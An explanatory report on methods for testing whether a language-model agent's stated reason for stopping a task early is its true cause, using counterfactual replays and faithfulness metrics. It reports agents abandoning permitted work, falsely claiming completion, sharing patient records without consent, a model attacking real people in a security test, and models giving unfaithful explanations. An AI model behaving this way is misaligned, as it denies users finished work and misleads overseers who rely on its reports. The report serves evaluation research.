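# Testing a language model's stated reason for stopping by changing the cause it names

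## When a language model stops early and says why

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a question or an instruction by producing text piece by piece. Companies now give these models jobs that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or arranging medical equipment for a patient. Sometimes a model stops before the job is done and gives a reason, for example that it has little room left, that the problem is too hard, or that the rest would take too long. An experimenter can often change the cause the model gave, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the model still stops.

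### How a run works and how it ends

Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, earlier messages and the model's own output all take up space in it, so a long job gradually fills it. Many recent models also write out intermediate working, called the reasoning trace, before they act or answer. Depending on the product, a user may see all of the trace, a summary or nothing.

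An agent is a model that uses tools. It can run a program or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it messages, runs its tools and enforces its limits. A run is one job from the first instruction to the end, and a transcript is the log of a run.

In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) built a test with all of these parts. In each of its 47 simulated cases, all based on real ones, an agent helps a patient get care. In one case, a patient with Medicare and Medicaid, two American public insurance programmes, needs a new walker. The agent must find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. It has eight tools, including one for asking people questions, one for requesting actions such as an order, and one called "finish" that closes the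 case. Each run has a limit of 150 actions. After every action, the software rebuilds a file showing what the agent has found and how many actions are left, and puts it into the agent's instructions.

A run can end in several ways. A model closes a message by producing an end token, which the harness treats as the end of the turn. If that message contains no tool call, many harnesses treat the job as over, while others wait for an explicit call to a tool such as "finish". An agent may also return a partial result, perhaps asking whether to continue, and leave the next move to the user. The harness can also cut the run off. At 150 actions, BABA-Bench blocks further case work but still allows the agent one call to "finish". A run that used all its actions can therefore end with the same tool call as a run that the agent abandoned with a hundred actions left, so anyone counting early stops has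 to check the action count as well as the last line of the log.

### Which endings count as early stops

A model stops early when it ends its work with required parts undone, even though it could continue. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a nearly equivalent agent failure, "premature termination", in which an agent stops before it has fully completed the task. The paper lists it beside two contrary faults, continuing after the task is complete and repeating earlier steps for no reason. An agent that the harness halts at action 150 with work left has not stopped early in this sense, because it cannot continue.

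A safety refusal differs because the obstacle is the content of the request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a safety flag on a prompt sent to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through its API produced a refusal instead of an answer. Evaluators could either have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retry the prompt or score the task as a failure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. If an evaluator scores refusals as failures, readers of the results table can't distinguish them from tasks the model abandoned halfway.

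A model can also be right that a task is impossible. An agent that searches for a file, establishes that nobody ever created it and reports this has acted correctly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document in which the developer reports its tests of the model) covers impossible tasks, and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses them under a separate heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Every case in BABA-Bench can be completed, so an agent that declares one impossible is wrong. Before a case entered the benchmark, a verifier program had to find at least one permitted route to every required outcome and then follow that route with only the tools and information an agent has. Vasudevan and colleagues ran the verifier again after adding delays, deadlines and decoy contacts.

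Users rarely have that kind of guarantee. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a dispute in November 2026 in which users on X accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. An Anthropic employee, Edwin Arbus, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and pointed to overcaution instead. He also acknowledged that for two days after the June launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had applied safeguards, invisible to users, to some language-model research. Users who received weak or unfinished work in those two days could not tell whether a safeguard, an ordinary mistake or an early stop was responsible.

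### How often agents stop early

Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 leading models three times on each of 47 cases, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs failed to reach every required outcome. In 744 of those failures (71%), the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Only 219 reached the action limit, which leaves 90 failed runs unaccounted for. The agents that finished early had usually made a real start. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation, meaning an action that changes something in the simulated case, such as submitting an order.

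The balance between stopping early and reaching the limit varies a great deal between models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash failed to complete 87 runs, all of which ended before the limit, and its runs averaged about 46 steps. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 33%. A higher limit might help Inkling, but it probably wouldn't help Gemini 3.7 Flash, which left most of its actions unused. The 71% figure comes from one benchmark with cases from one platform, so it doesn't estimate how often agents stop early in general, but it does show that we can't assume most unfinished runs reached the limit.

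Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models available, on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. General weakness seems a poor explanation, since the evaluation organisation METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on an AI research task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

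The 63% figure is a journalist's summary and calls for more caution than the BABA-Bench count. A quitting rate combines runs in which the model could have continued, runs in which it refused, and runs in which it correctly judged an experiment impossible or unnecessary. It also doesn't show what reasons the model gave.

### The reasons models give

The stated reason is what the model says, in its reasoning or its message to the user, about why it stopped. The cited cause is the factor the model names. Suppose the agent in the walker case obtains the prescription and then calls "finish" without ordering the walker. The agent could explain this in at least five ways.

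A language model might write that it is almost out of context and that the order should wait for a new session. The cause it cites is then a number of tokens, which the harness can count. The software company Cognition introduced the term "context anxiety" for early stops that it attributed to the model's belief that it was running out of context. BABA-Bench agents see a related number, the count of remaining actions.

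The agent might also write that the supplier's requirements are too complicated to sort out. Difficulty can't be counted directly, but some things that correlate with it can be measured. Across the 47 cases, Vasudevan and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the length of the verified route and the share of runs that passed, where −1 would mean that every longer route had a lower pass rate. They also found that removing obstacles can fail to make a case easier. When they took out the added delays, deadlines and decoys, the pass rate fell by 7.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 11.3 for Muse Spark 1.2, possibly because some of those obstacles had carried useful information.

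A third message might state that the agent stopped because the clinic will need three days to answer and the agent cannot wait that long. A human advocate would have to wait the full three days. In BABA-Bench, the agent can use a tool to move a simulated clock forward, which takes one action, so the delay hardly matters unless a deadline falls within those three days. An agent can therefore give a reason that would be good for a human but does not fit its own situation.

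An explanation based on effort is a looser claim. The agent might write that ordering the walker would need another dozen calls and that this is a sensible place to stop. It is citing the amount of work left, weighed against what the work seems to be worth. Observers also readily explain agents' behavior by effort, and they can be wrong. In BABA-Bench, agents sometimes break procedural rules, for instance by sharing a patient's records without consent. Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same case and found that the rule-breaking run was six steps longer on average and was the shorter one in only 33% of 75 pairs. These results count against the guess that agents break the rules to save steps.

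Finally, the agent might write that it is tired after so many calls. No quantity in the harness corresponds to tiredness. Models learn from text in which many people stop because they are tired, so a model can reproduce the phrase regardless of what is happening inside it.

Many early stops come with no stated reason because the model presents the job as done, which leaves an experimenter no shortage, difficulty or deadline to change. Two reviewers labelled the closing summaries of the BABA-Bench runs without knowing the model or case, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs with required outcomes missing. Claude Opus 5 had finished the job in 88% of the runs where it clearly claimed to, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels involve some judgement, since the first two reviewers agreed only moderately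 (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Where the reason appears

A model can state its reason for stopping in the reasoning trace before the stop, in the closing message, or in answer to a later question. The place matters because each new token a model produces depends on the tokens before it. If "I have few tokens left" appears in the reasoning before the call to "finish", that sentence was part of the input from which the model produced the call. It could therefore have influenced the call, though it may not have.

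The order is less favourable with a closing message. In the usual format for tool calls, the tool's name comes before its contents, so a model has already chosen to finish by the time it writes the summary inside a "finish" call. The summary may repeat a consideration from earlier in the run, or it may introduce a reason that played no part in the choice.

If the model is asked later why it stopped, its answer is even further removed from the cause, because it generates the explanation with the stop already in the transcript. A question like "Did you run out of context?" can also suggest a cause, unlike the more open "Why did you stop?"

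A model's statements in different places can also conflict. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security test at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This behaviour was an attack rather than an early stop, and nobody has shown that reasons for stopping conflict in the same way. But a researcher who had collected only the direct answers would have reached a very different conclusion from one who had read only the reasoning, so a study of early stops has to record where the model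 gave each reason.

### Would the model have gone on?

Reading transcripts more closely has not worked very well as a way to find out why a run failed. Bi and colleagues assembled failed runs with known causes, partly by inserting faults such as premature termination into successful runs, and had language models identify the failures from the transcripts. The best model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, was right 18.15% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be working from a log of what happened, which doesn't include a run in which the agent had more tokens or an easier task.

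One experiment in BABA-Bench comes close to a rerun with the named cause changed. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case and kept all other settings the same. The pass rate, meaning the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule, rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Because only complete runs can pass, Gemini 3.7 Flash's share of incomplete runs must have fallen from about 62% to at most 8.5%. Before the change, all of its incomplete runs had ended with actions remaining, so having to find the route was evidently a major cause of those early stops.

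However, the experiment did not start from anything the agents had said. If an agent had written that it was stopping because it could not work out whom to call next, the result would have supported that reason. If it had written that it was short of tokens, the same result would have cast doubt on that reason, and the natural next step would have been to rerun the case with more tokens. Whenever a model gives a reason for stopping early, the question is whether it would have continued if the factor it named had been different.

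## What a stated reason claims about causes

When a model writes "I stopped because I was running out of tokens", it claims that few tokens remained, that it believed this, and that this belief caused it to stop. Each claim needs its own evidence. The harness log shows how many tokens remained. The belief is harder to establish, though an experimenter can ask the model to estimate how many tokens remain or look at how much further work it plans. To test whether the belief caused the stop, the experimenter has to compare the run with others in which the model believed something different.

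In this report, a model "believes" that 5,000 tokens remain if it plans and acts as though 5,000 remain, whether or not it is conscious.

### How the three claims come apart

This table uses invented figures for the earlier example of an agent that should order a walker but stops before placing the order. In every row, the agent writes that it was running out of tokens.

| Were tokens short? | Did the model believe so? | Did the belief produce the stop? | What happened |
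|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5,000 tokens remained, the model had the right figure, and it stopped for that reason |
| No | Yes | Yes | 140,000 remained, the model took the figure to be 5,000, and it stopped for that reason |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5,000 remained and the model had the right figure, but it stopped because it could not work out the supplier's requirements |
| No | Yes | No | The model had the wrong figure, but the supplier's requirements made it stop |
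| Yes | No | No | The model had no view about its limit and wrote a familiar phrase that happened to be true |
| No | No | No | The model had no view about its limit and wrote a familiar phrase that was false |

The table has six rows and not eight because a belief the model did not hold cannot have produced the stop.

The important case for testing is an agent that stops because it believes it has 5,000 tokens left when it has 140,000. Its stated reason correctly names the cause of stopping, even though the token count is wrong. A user who looks only at the log will see plenty of unused tokens and may decide that the model invented an excuse. But correcting the figure would have kept this agent working. An agent that had the same false belief but stopped because of the supplier's requirements would have stopped even with the correct figure.

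Philosophers describe this pattern in people. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes what moved him, her supposed infidelity, from what explains the killing, the fact that he believed in it. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be his reason or only an apparent one. An experimenter does not need to settle that dispute, because the belief explains the act on either view.

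People can also be aware of one reason and act on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who could hoover early because there will be no time later, or because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person may recognise both reasons and act on only one. The philosopher Donald Davidson used this possibility to argue that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. An agent that correctly notes that it has 5,000 tokens left, but stops because of the supplier's paperwork, is like someone who mentions the lack of time but hoovers to annoy the neighbour.

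### From the actual limit to the stop

The steps between a limit and a stop form a chain:

actual limit (A) → displayed limit (D) → believed limit (B) → stop (S)

The harness enforces A, and some harnesses also show the model a figure, D. The model's belief B can depend on D, the length of the conversation, and habits from training. S is 1 if the model stops early and 0 if it continues.

The stated reason, R, is a separate output. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write one equation for a model's decision and another for its explanation. The same can be done for stopping:

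B = b(D, H, U₁)
S = s(B, H, U₂)
R = r(B, S, H, U₃)

H stands for everything else in the transcript, including the task and its difficulty, and each U stands for random variation. Because the report function r and the stopping function s are different, B can strongly influence the report without affecting the stop. A model that cites tokens as its reason can therefore be sincere, in a loose sense, and still be wrong about why it stopped.

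This version of the equations applies when the model gives its reason in a closing message or a later answer. If the reason appears in the reasoning trace before the stop, R should also be an input to s.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that a change of framing can shift what models report about their own states while their functional state stays fixed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its predictions may also alter how it makes them. An experimenter who adds "explain why if you stop" to a prompt should therefore add it to every condition.

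The chain also determines where the experimenter has to make a change. If the experimenter raises A and leaves D alone, a model that never sees A can't respond to the change, so an unchanged rate of stopping is not evidence about its beliefs. Changing D is more useful, provided that B follows. Because the experimenter can't set a model's beliefs directly, they need a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the model registered the change.

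A nearly full context might also lead a model to stop regardless of what it believes about the remaining space. The lack of space might make the model work badly, and working badly might lead it to stop. Shortage and stopping would then occur together, but the model's stated reason would still be wrong about the cause.

### Setting a cause and observing it

Suppose a model stops early more often when it has few tokens left. This would be weak evidence that the shortage causes the stops, because hard tasks use up tokens and also give the model other reasons to stop.

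The standard illustration is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a value from setting it with a "do" operator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm when someone observes a low reading, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability when someone sets the reading low. In Pearl's scheme, an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For the agent, do(D = 5,000) means that the display shows 5,000 regardless of what the harness enforces.

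The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock spell out what a proper intervention requires. Applied to the displayed limit, their conditions are these:

- The intervention alone fixes the displayed limit.
- It affects stopping only by way of that limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the fault with a placebo effect, where patients recover because someone treated them, although the drug does nothing. A message that raises the figure and also urges the model to keep going has the same fault.
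- Nothing that affects stopping by another route decides which runs get the intervention. An experimenter who raises the limit only in runs that are going well breaks this condition, and random assignment keeps to it.
- Other causes of stopping keep the values they had.

The effect of the displayed limit is then a difference between two rates:

P(S = 1 | do(D = 5,000)) − P(S = 1 | do(D = 140,000))

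If the agent stops early in 80% of runs at the low figure and 25% at the high one, the effect is 55 percentage points. This result applies only to that task and transcript. The same change could have a large effect on an easy task and none on a task the model would abandon anyway.

For a single run, the question is whether the model would still have stopped if only the figure had been different. One rerun cannot settle this, because a model samples its output. If 20% of runs continue even at the low figure, a run that continues at the high figure might have continued at the low one too. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives this randomness as one reason existing tests of explanations do not suit language models, since identical inputs can produce different answers and explanations. For a test of stopping, though, it is mainly a reason to run the model many times at each figure and compare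 how often it stops.

Some theories of causation have difficulty treating an absence, such as a shortage, as a cause. If a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect, a gardener who fails to water a plant did not cause its death. The gardener did cause it on the interventionist account, because watering the plant would have changed the outcome. By the same reasoning, a lack of tokens can count as a cause of stopping.

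### Two ways to test an explanation

Most research on whether models explain themselves truthfully starts with a factor that the experimenter inserts, such as a hint added to a question. The experimenter checks that the hint changes the model's answer, then looks for the hint in the model's explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues did it in 2025. According to Šekrst and Geld's summary of the results in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), models acted on hints that their written reasoning never mentioned.

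A model's stated reason can leave out a cause that had a very large effect on its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions with an added sentence that attributes a wrong answer to an outside judge, such as a domain expert. The sentence made four models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the experimenters asked the models in a separate turn to explain their answers, three credited the sentence in at most 1.8% of cases and the fourth in 6.4%.

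Leaving out a hint is not quite the same as giving a false explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests which check whether a model mentions a hint count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any short text leaves out much of what a network computes. When they allowed models more computation when answering, the rate at which models mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

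A test of a stated reason for stopping starts instead with the factor the model named, and the experimenter varies that factor to see whether the behaviour changes. The test doesn't penalise the model for omitting other causes, so Zaman and Srivastava's objection has much less force here. A model that says it stopped for lack of tokens may have left out many other influences, but it has claimed that the lack of tokens was one reason it stopped.

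A model can pass either test and fail the other. One model might list every feature of its situation whenever it stops, including the token count, the difficulty, the hour and the user's tone. It would mention anything an experimenter inserted, but most of the features it cited would have no effect on whether it stopped. Another model might name one real cause each time and never mention the rest. Experimenters who varied that cause would confirm the stated reason, but the model would repeatedly fail to mention hints they inserted.

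In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found both failures in answers to a single question. In the question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, nearly always chose "undetermined". Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect.

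This example resembles an early stop, because the model declines to commit and gives a reason. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 both attributed their answer to the ambiguity of the question. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the question was still ambiguous, but both models now often picked the man who had asked for help. Ambiguity alone had therefore not been enough to keep them from choosing. To find out whether it contributed, an experimenter would have to remove the ambiguity and leave the information about wealth in place.

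A model's ordinary behaviour sometimes already contradicts its stated reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that put a hint into a model's reasoning to make it leave an expected item out of its answer. In one example, a model omits Einstein from an answer about the twentieth century and explains that most of his work came earlier. Without the hint, Einstein appeared in about 99% of answers. The dates of his work were the same in those runs, so they can hardly explain the omission. Similarly, if a model cites a limit of 200,000 tokens as its reason for stopping but nearly always finishes the same job under that limit, the reason is doubtful even before anyone changes the limit.

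People fail both tests too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In another study, students read an extract from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves from general ideas about what causes what, just as an outsider would. A model trained on human writing can draw on many such ideas, including the idea that people stop when they run out of room.

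The studies do not show that such reports are worthless. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case, because the causes of a decision are not the proper target of introspection. Šekrst and Geld draw on a related distinction from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. People can be good at reporting what they had in mind during a task but poor at explaining why they acted, because explaining requires a further inference. A model might likewise be right that it was attending to its token count but wrong that the count made it stop.

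Another old objection is easier to answer for models. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that effects measured across groups cannot establish what any one person could or could not know about their own mind. An experimenter cannot have a shopper choose among the stockings again with no memory of the first choice, but can restart a model from the same point many times. The comparison can therefore apply to the particular run in which the model gave its reason.

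### Formal definitions of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right. They have no agreed way to measure faithfulness, and the main definitions concern different steps in the process that produces the behaviour.

Matton and colleagues compare two scores for each concept C in a question x, such as the men's wealth. The causal effect, CE, measures how far the model's answers Y shift when the concept changes:

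CE(x, C) = the average, over alternative values c′, of D_KL( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as a cause, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. The model's faithfulness on that question is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across all the question's concepts. In the bake-sale question, GPT-4o had a CE of 0.03 and an EE of 1.00 for the men's tasks, and a CE of 0.64 and an EE of 0.00 for their wealth. Its faithfulness was −0.34, with a wide 90% interval (−0.92 to 0.28) because there were so few concepts.

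To apply this to stopping, let Y be "stops" or "continues" and let C be the displayed limit. If raising the limit reduces early stops from 80% to 20%, CE is about 0.83. If it reduces them only to 78%, CE is about 0.001. An EE near 1 and a CE near 0 mean that the model almost always gives the limit as its reason, but changing the limit has little effect on whether it stops.

The divergence has no direction, so a change that raises stopping from 50% to 80% gets the same score as one that lowers it to 20%, though only a drop supports the model's reason. A good overall correlation can also hide a bad explanation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question although it almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which clearly affected its answers.

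Cheah and colleagues use a simpler pair of yes-or-no scores. They insert a word or a biased hint into a prompt. Influence is 1 if the model's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Mention is 1 if the explanation cites the insertion and 0 otherwise. An explanation is faithful when the two scores agree, and the score for a whole dataset is the correlation between them. Cheah and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues test only insertions that had an influence. Checking a stated reason for stopping involves only factors that the model mentioned, so it overlaps with Chen and colleagues' test only where a factor was both influential and mentioned. The cited cause is also present in the original run and the experimenter removes it, so the mention has to come from the run before the change.

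Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models to predict which insertions had changed their answers. On test questions, the correlation between the models' predictions and the actual changes rose from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when the models explained their answers, they generally failed to mention those insertions, and they improved only when reinforcement learning directly rewarded mentioning them. A model may therefore answer yes to "Did the token limit affect you?" but not mention the limit when asked "Why did you stop?"

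In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) change the reasoning text itself. They insert a passage that argues for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare the result with its normal output. They count the reasoning as faithful if the reasoning and the answer take the same position within each output, unless the model openly justifies a switch, and if the inserted passage changes the position of the reasoning or of the answer. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed this standard, mostly because the reasoning and the answer did not match.

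To apply this method to stopping, an experimenter would write "I have plenty of tokens left" into the trace and watch whether the model continues. If it did, the experimenter would know that such a sentence can influence a stop, but not whether the displayed limit had any influence, because nobody had changed the limit. One of Han and colleagues' precautions still applies. They count only cases in which the inserted passage opposes the model's original position, since otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative. Raising the limit would be equally uninformative if the model had already estimated that it had plenty of tokens.

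Another approach is to judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model tested improved such predictions, and that for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictor's errors. This is good evidence for taking stated reasons seriously as hypotheses, but a stated reason can improve predictions without naming the right cause. If a model cites tokens as its reason for stopping mainly on long, difficult jobs, that reason will help an observer predict early stops even if difficulty causes all of them.

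### The argument from an unchanged stop

Suppose an experimenter changes the cited cause, X, and the model goes on stopping. The inference against the stated reason then runs as follows:

1. The model cited X as its reason for stopping.
2. The experimenter changed X and left everything else that affects stopping as it was.
3. The model registered the change.
4. The model stopped as often as before, and no later.
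5. Therefore X did not cause the stop.

The argument also relies on the assumption that removing a cause of the stop would have made some difference to whether the model stopped. This usually holds, but it fails under overdetermination, when another cause was enough to stop the model by itself.

Premise 2 requires a clean intervention in Woodward and Hitchcock's sense, and careless rewording can easily spoil one. The change also has to be big enough. If the agent estimates that ordering the walker will take 30,000 tokens, raising its limit from 5,000 to 20,000 is still not enough, and it may reasonably stop again for the reason it gave.

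Premise 3 is needed to ensure that the experiment tests the right X, because the agent's reason concerns what it believed and the experimenter changed only what it saw. An agent that ignored the new figure would also satisfy premise 4, even though its original reason could still be correct. Premise 4 depends on the number of runs, because a handful can easily miss a real drop in stopping.

The conclusion contradicts only the causal part of the model's stated reason. The model may have been running low on tokens, and it may have had that information. The conclusion also doesn't show that the model lied, since a lie would require it to have had access to the real cause and named a different one.

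Premise 1 is included to connect the result to something the model said. The BABA-Bench experiment with verified routes lacked that connection. The causal inference does not depend on Premise 1 and would work for any factor an experimenter chose to change.

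## How the experiment is run, step by step

A complete test of a stated reason has six steps:

1. Collect runs in which the model stopped early, and save whatever it takes to restart them.
2. Code the reason the model gave in each run, and check that the coders agree.
3. Choose a change to the cited cause.
4. Rewind each run to a point before the stop.
5. Continue from that point with the change, and again without it.
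6. Compare how often and how soon the model stops.

The unchanged replays in step 5 are easy to leave out, and the result can be badly wrong without them.

### Collecting stops and coding the reasons

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example of an early stop from a log. The model Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research task in several stages. It ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds, before writing any experiment code, with a message that it was stopping after the first stage and was "Ready for your next instruction." An experimenter could test this stated reason by telling the model at the start that no further instructions will come.

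Models give some reasons rarely, so collecting enough stops that cite them can take many runs. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of two to twelve hours. The agent ended the run itself in 65.6% of cases, typically after using about a third of its time. It claimed the work was complete in 86.7% of those cases and mentioned time in only 3.4%, or about 15 runs. At that rate, collecting 100 stops that mention time would take about 4,500 runs.

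Coders then record which cause the model cited, where it cited it, and any other causes it named. They should finish before the replays begin, so that the results can't influence the labels. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) used language models to code reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The coding models counted remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. They were told to ignore remarks that the puzzle was hard, unless the remark tied the difficulty to the length of the answer. A study of stopping needs the same distinction, because a shortage of room and a hard problem call for different interventions.

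Six judge models agreed with one another 77.9% of the time. Three people who labelled 50 of the traces reached a kappa of only 0.48, and the kappa between the panel and the human consensus was 0.42. The percentage looks better partly because coders often agree by chance, which kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 20% of traces contained such a remark. Two coders labeling at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so an observed agreement of 77.9% would give a kappa of about 0.31.

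Training the coders probably helps. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 536 runs in which teams of agents failed. Their annotators practised on examples with known labels, then three of them worked independently and a fourth made the final decision. The three agreed on the main category of failure with a kappa of 0.62. Coding errors usually shrink the measured effect. Suppose a larger budget cuts stopping by 30 percentage points in runs that really cite tokens and does nothing in other runs. If a fifth of the runs labelled as citing tokens are mislabelled, the measured drop will be only 24 points.

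### Making the change and restoring the run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists several ways to intervene in a recorded run: forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing earlier messages or swapping in another model. For the agent that stops before ordering the walker and cites a shortage of tokens, the natural choice is to change the message that shows 5,000 remaining tokens so that it shows 140,000. The experimenter should also raise the enforced limit, or the harness may cut off the replay. Forcing the agent to place the order wouldn't test its stated reason. A placebo edit, which changes the message's wording but not the budget, can show whether rewording alone has an effect.

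To restore a run, an experimenter must restore the agent's messages and any files and databases it has altered. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office for an online shop. They repeated every recorded action up to the restart point and checked that each result matched the original exactly before they changed anything. Real software is harder to restore. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, could reconstruct only 70 of 94 coding runs, because the others printed values that differed each time. Luan and colleagues fed the recorded results back to the agents until the restart point, but they couldn't control what happened afterwards. In one replay, a request to Wikipedia that had originally succeeded returned an error. An experimenter should therefore alternate changed and unchanged replays, so that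 temporary problems on an outside server affect both equally.

Canale and Soulis then let the same agent continue five times after a changed action and five times after the original action, and took the difference between the two success rates. They call the replays with the original action a "placebo", but these replays contain no placebo edit. The changes were corrections proposed by other models, and they measured success at the task, so they tested diagnoses of failure rather than stated reasons for stopping. The replay procedure would be the same for either purpose.

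### Why the unchanged replay matters

Because sampling is random, a run that stopped once may continue when repeated. The temperature setting controls this randomness, but setting it to zero doesn't fully prevent the problem. Shah points out that hosted models still vary at zero because of rounding differences on shared servers, and that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting.

Luan and colleagues measured how the starting point of a rerun affects whether a failure recurs, using a temperature of zero throughout. When they restarted failed tasks from the beginning without any change, the same failure recurred in 67.97% of attempts. When they replayed the runs from just before the failure, it recurred in 80.78%. If they had added a useless instruction to the full reruns and compared them with the original runs, the instruction would have appeared to remove about a third of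 the failures.

This error makes the intervention look more effective because the experimenter chose only runs that stopped. Some of these runs were almost certain to stop, while others could have gone either way. When the experimenter repeats them all, some of the uncertain ones continue, so the stopping rate falls even though nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It works in the other direction too. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

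The following figures are invented. An experimenter collects 100 runs in which the agent stopped and cited a shortage of tokens, then replays each run once with the original budget and once with a larger one.

| | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Original runs | 100 | 0 |
| Replays with the original budget | 70 | 30 |
| Replays with the larger budget | 45 | 55 |

Comparing the larger budget with the original runs suggests an effect of 55 percentage points. But 30 of the 100 runs continued on a second try without any extra tokens, so the effect of the budget is 70 − 45 = 25 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly:

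0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.25 ± 0.13

That gives an interval of about 12 to 38 points. The formula treats the two sets of replays as independent, although each run appears in both. Suppose 35 runs stopped only with the original budget, 10 stopped only with the larger one, 35 stopped with both and 20 stopped with neither. Accounting for the pairing then narrows the interval slightly, to about 13 to 37 points. McNemar's test, which Luan and colleagues used for paired comparisons, uses only the 45 runs in which the two replays differed.

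Replaying each run several times gives a steadier estimate. However, five replays each of 100 runs are not equivalent to 500 separate runs, because replays of the same run share a history. The analysis should treat the original run as the unit, as Canale and Soulis do. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) also uses repeated unchanged replays to measure a "noise floor", the amount by which outcomes vary on their own.

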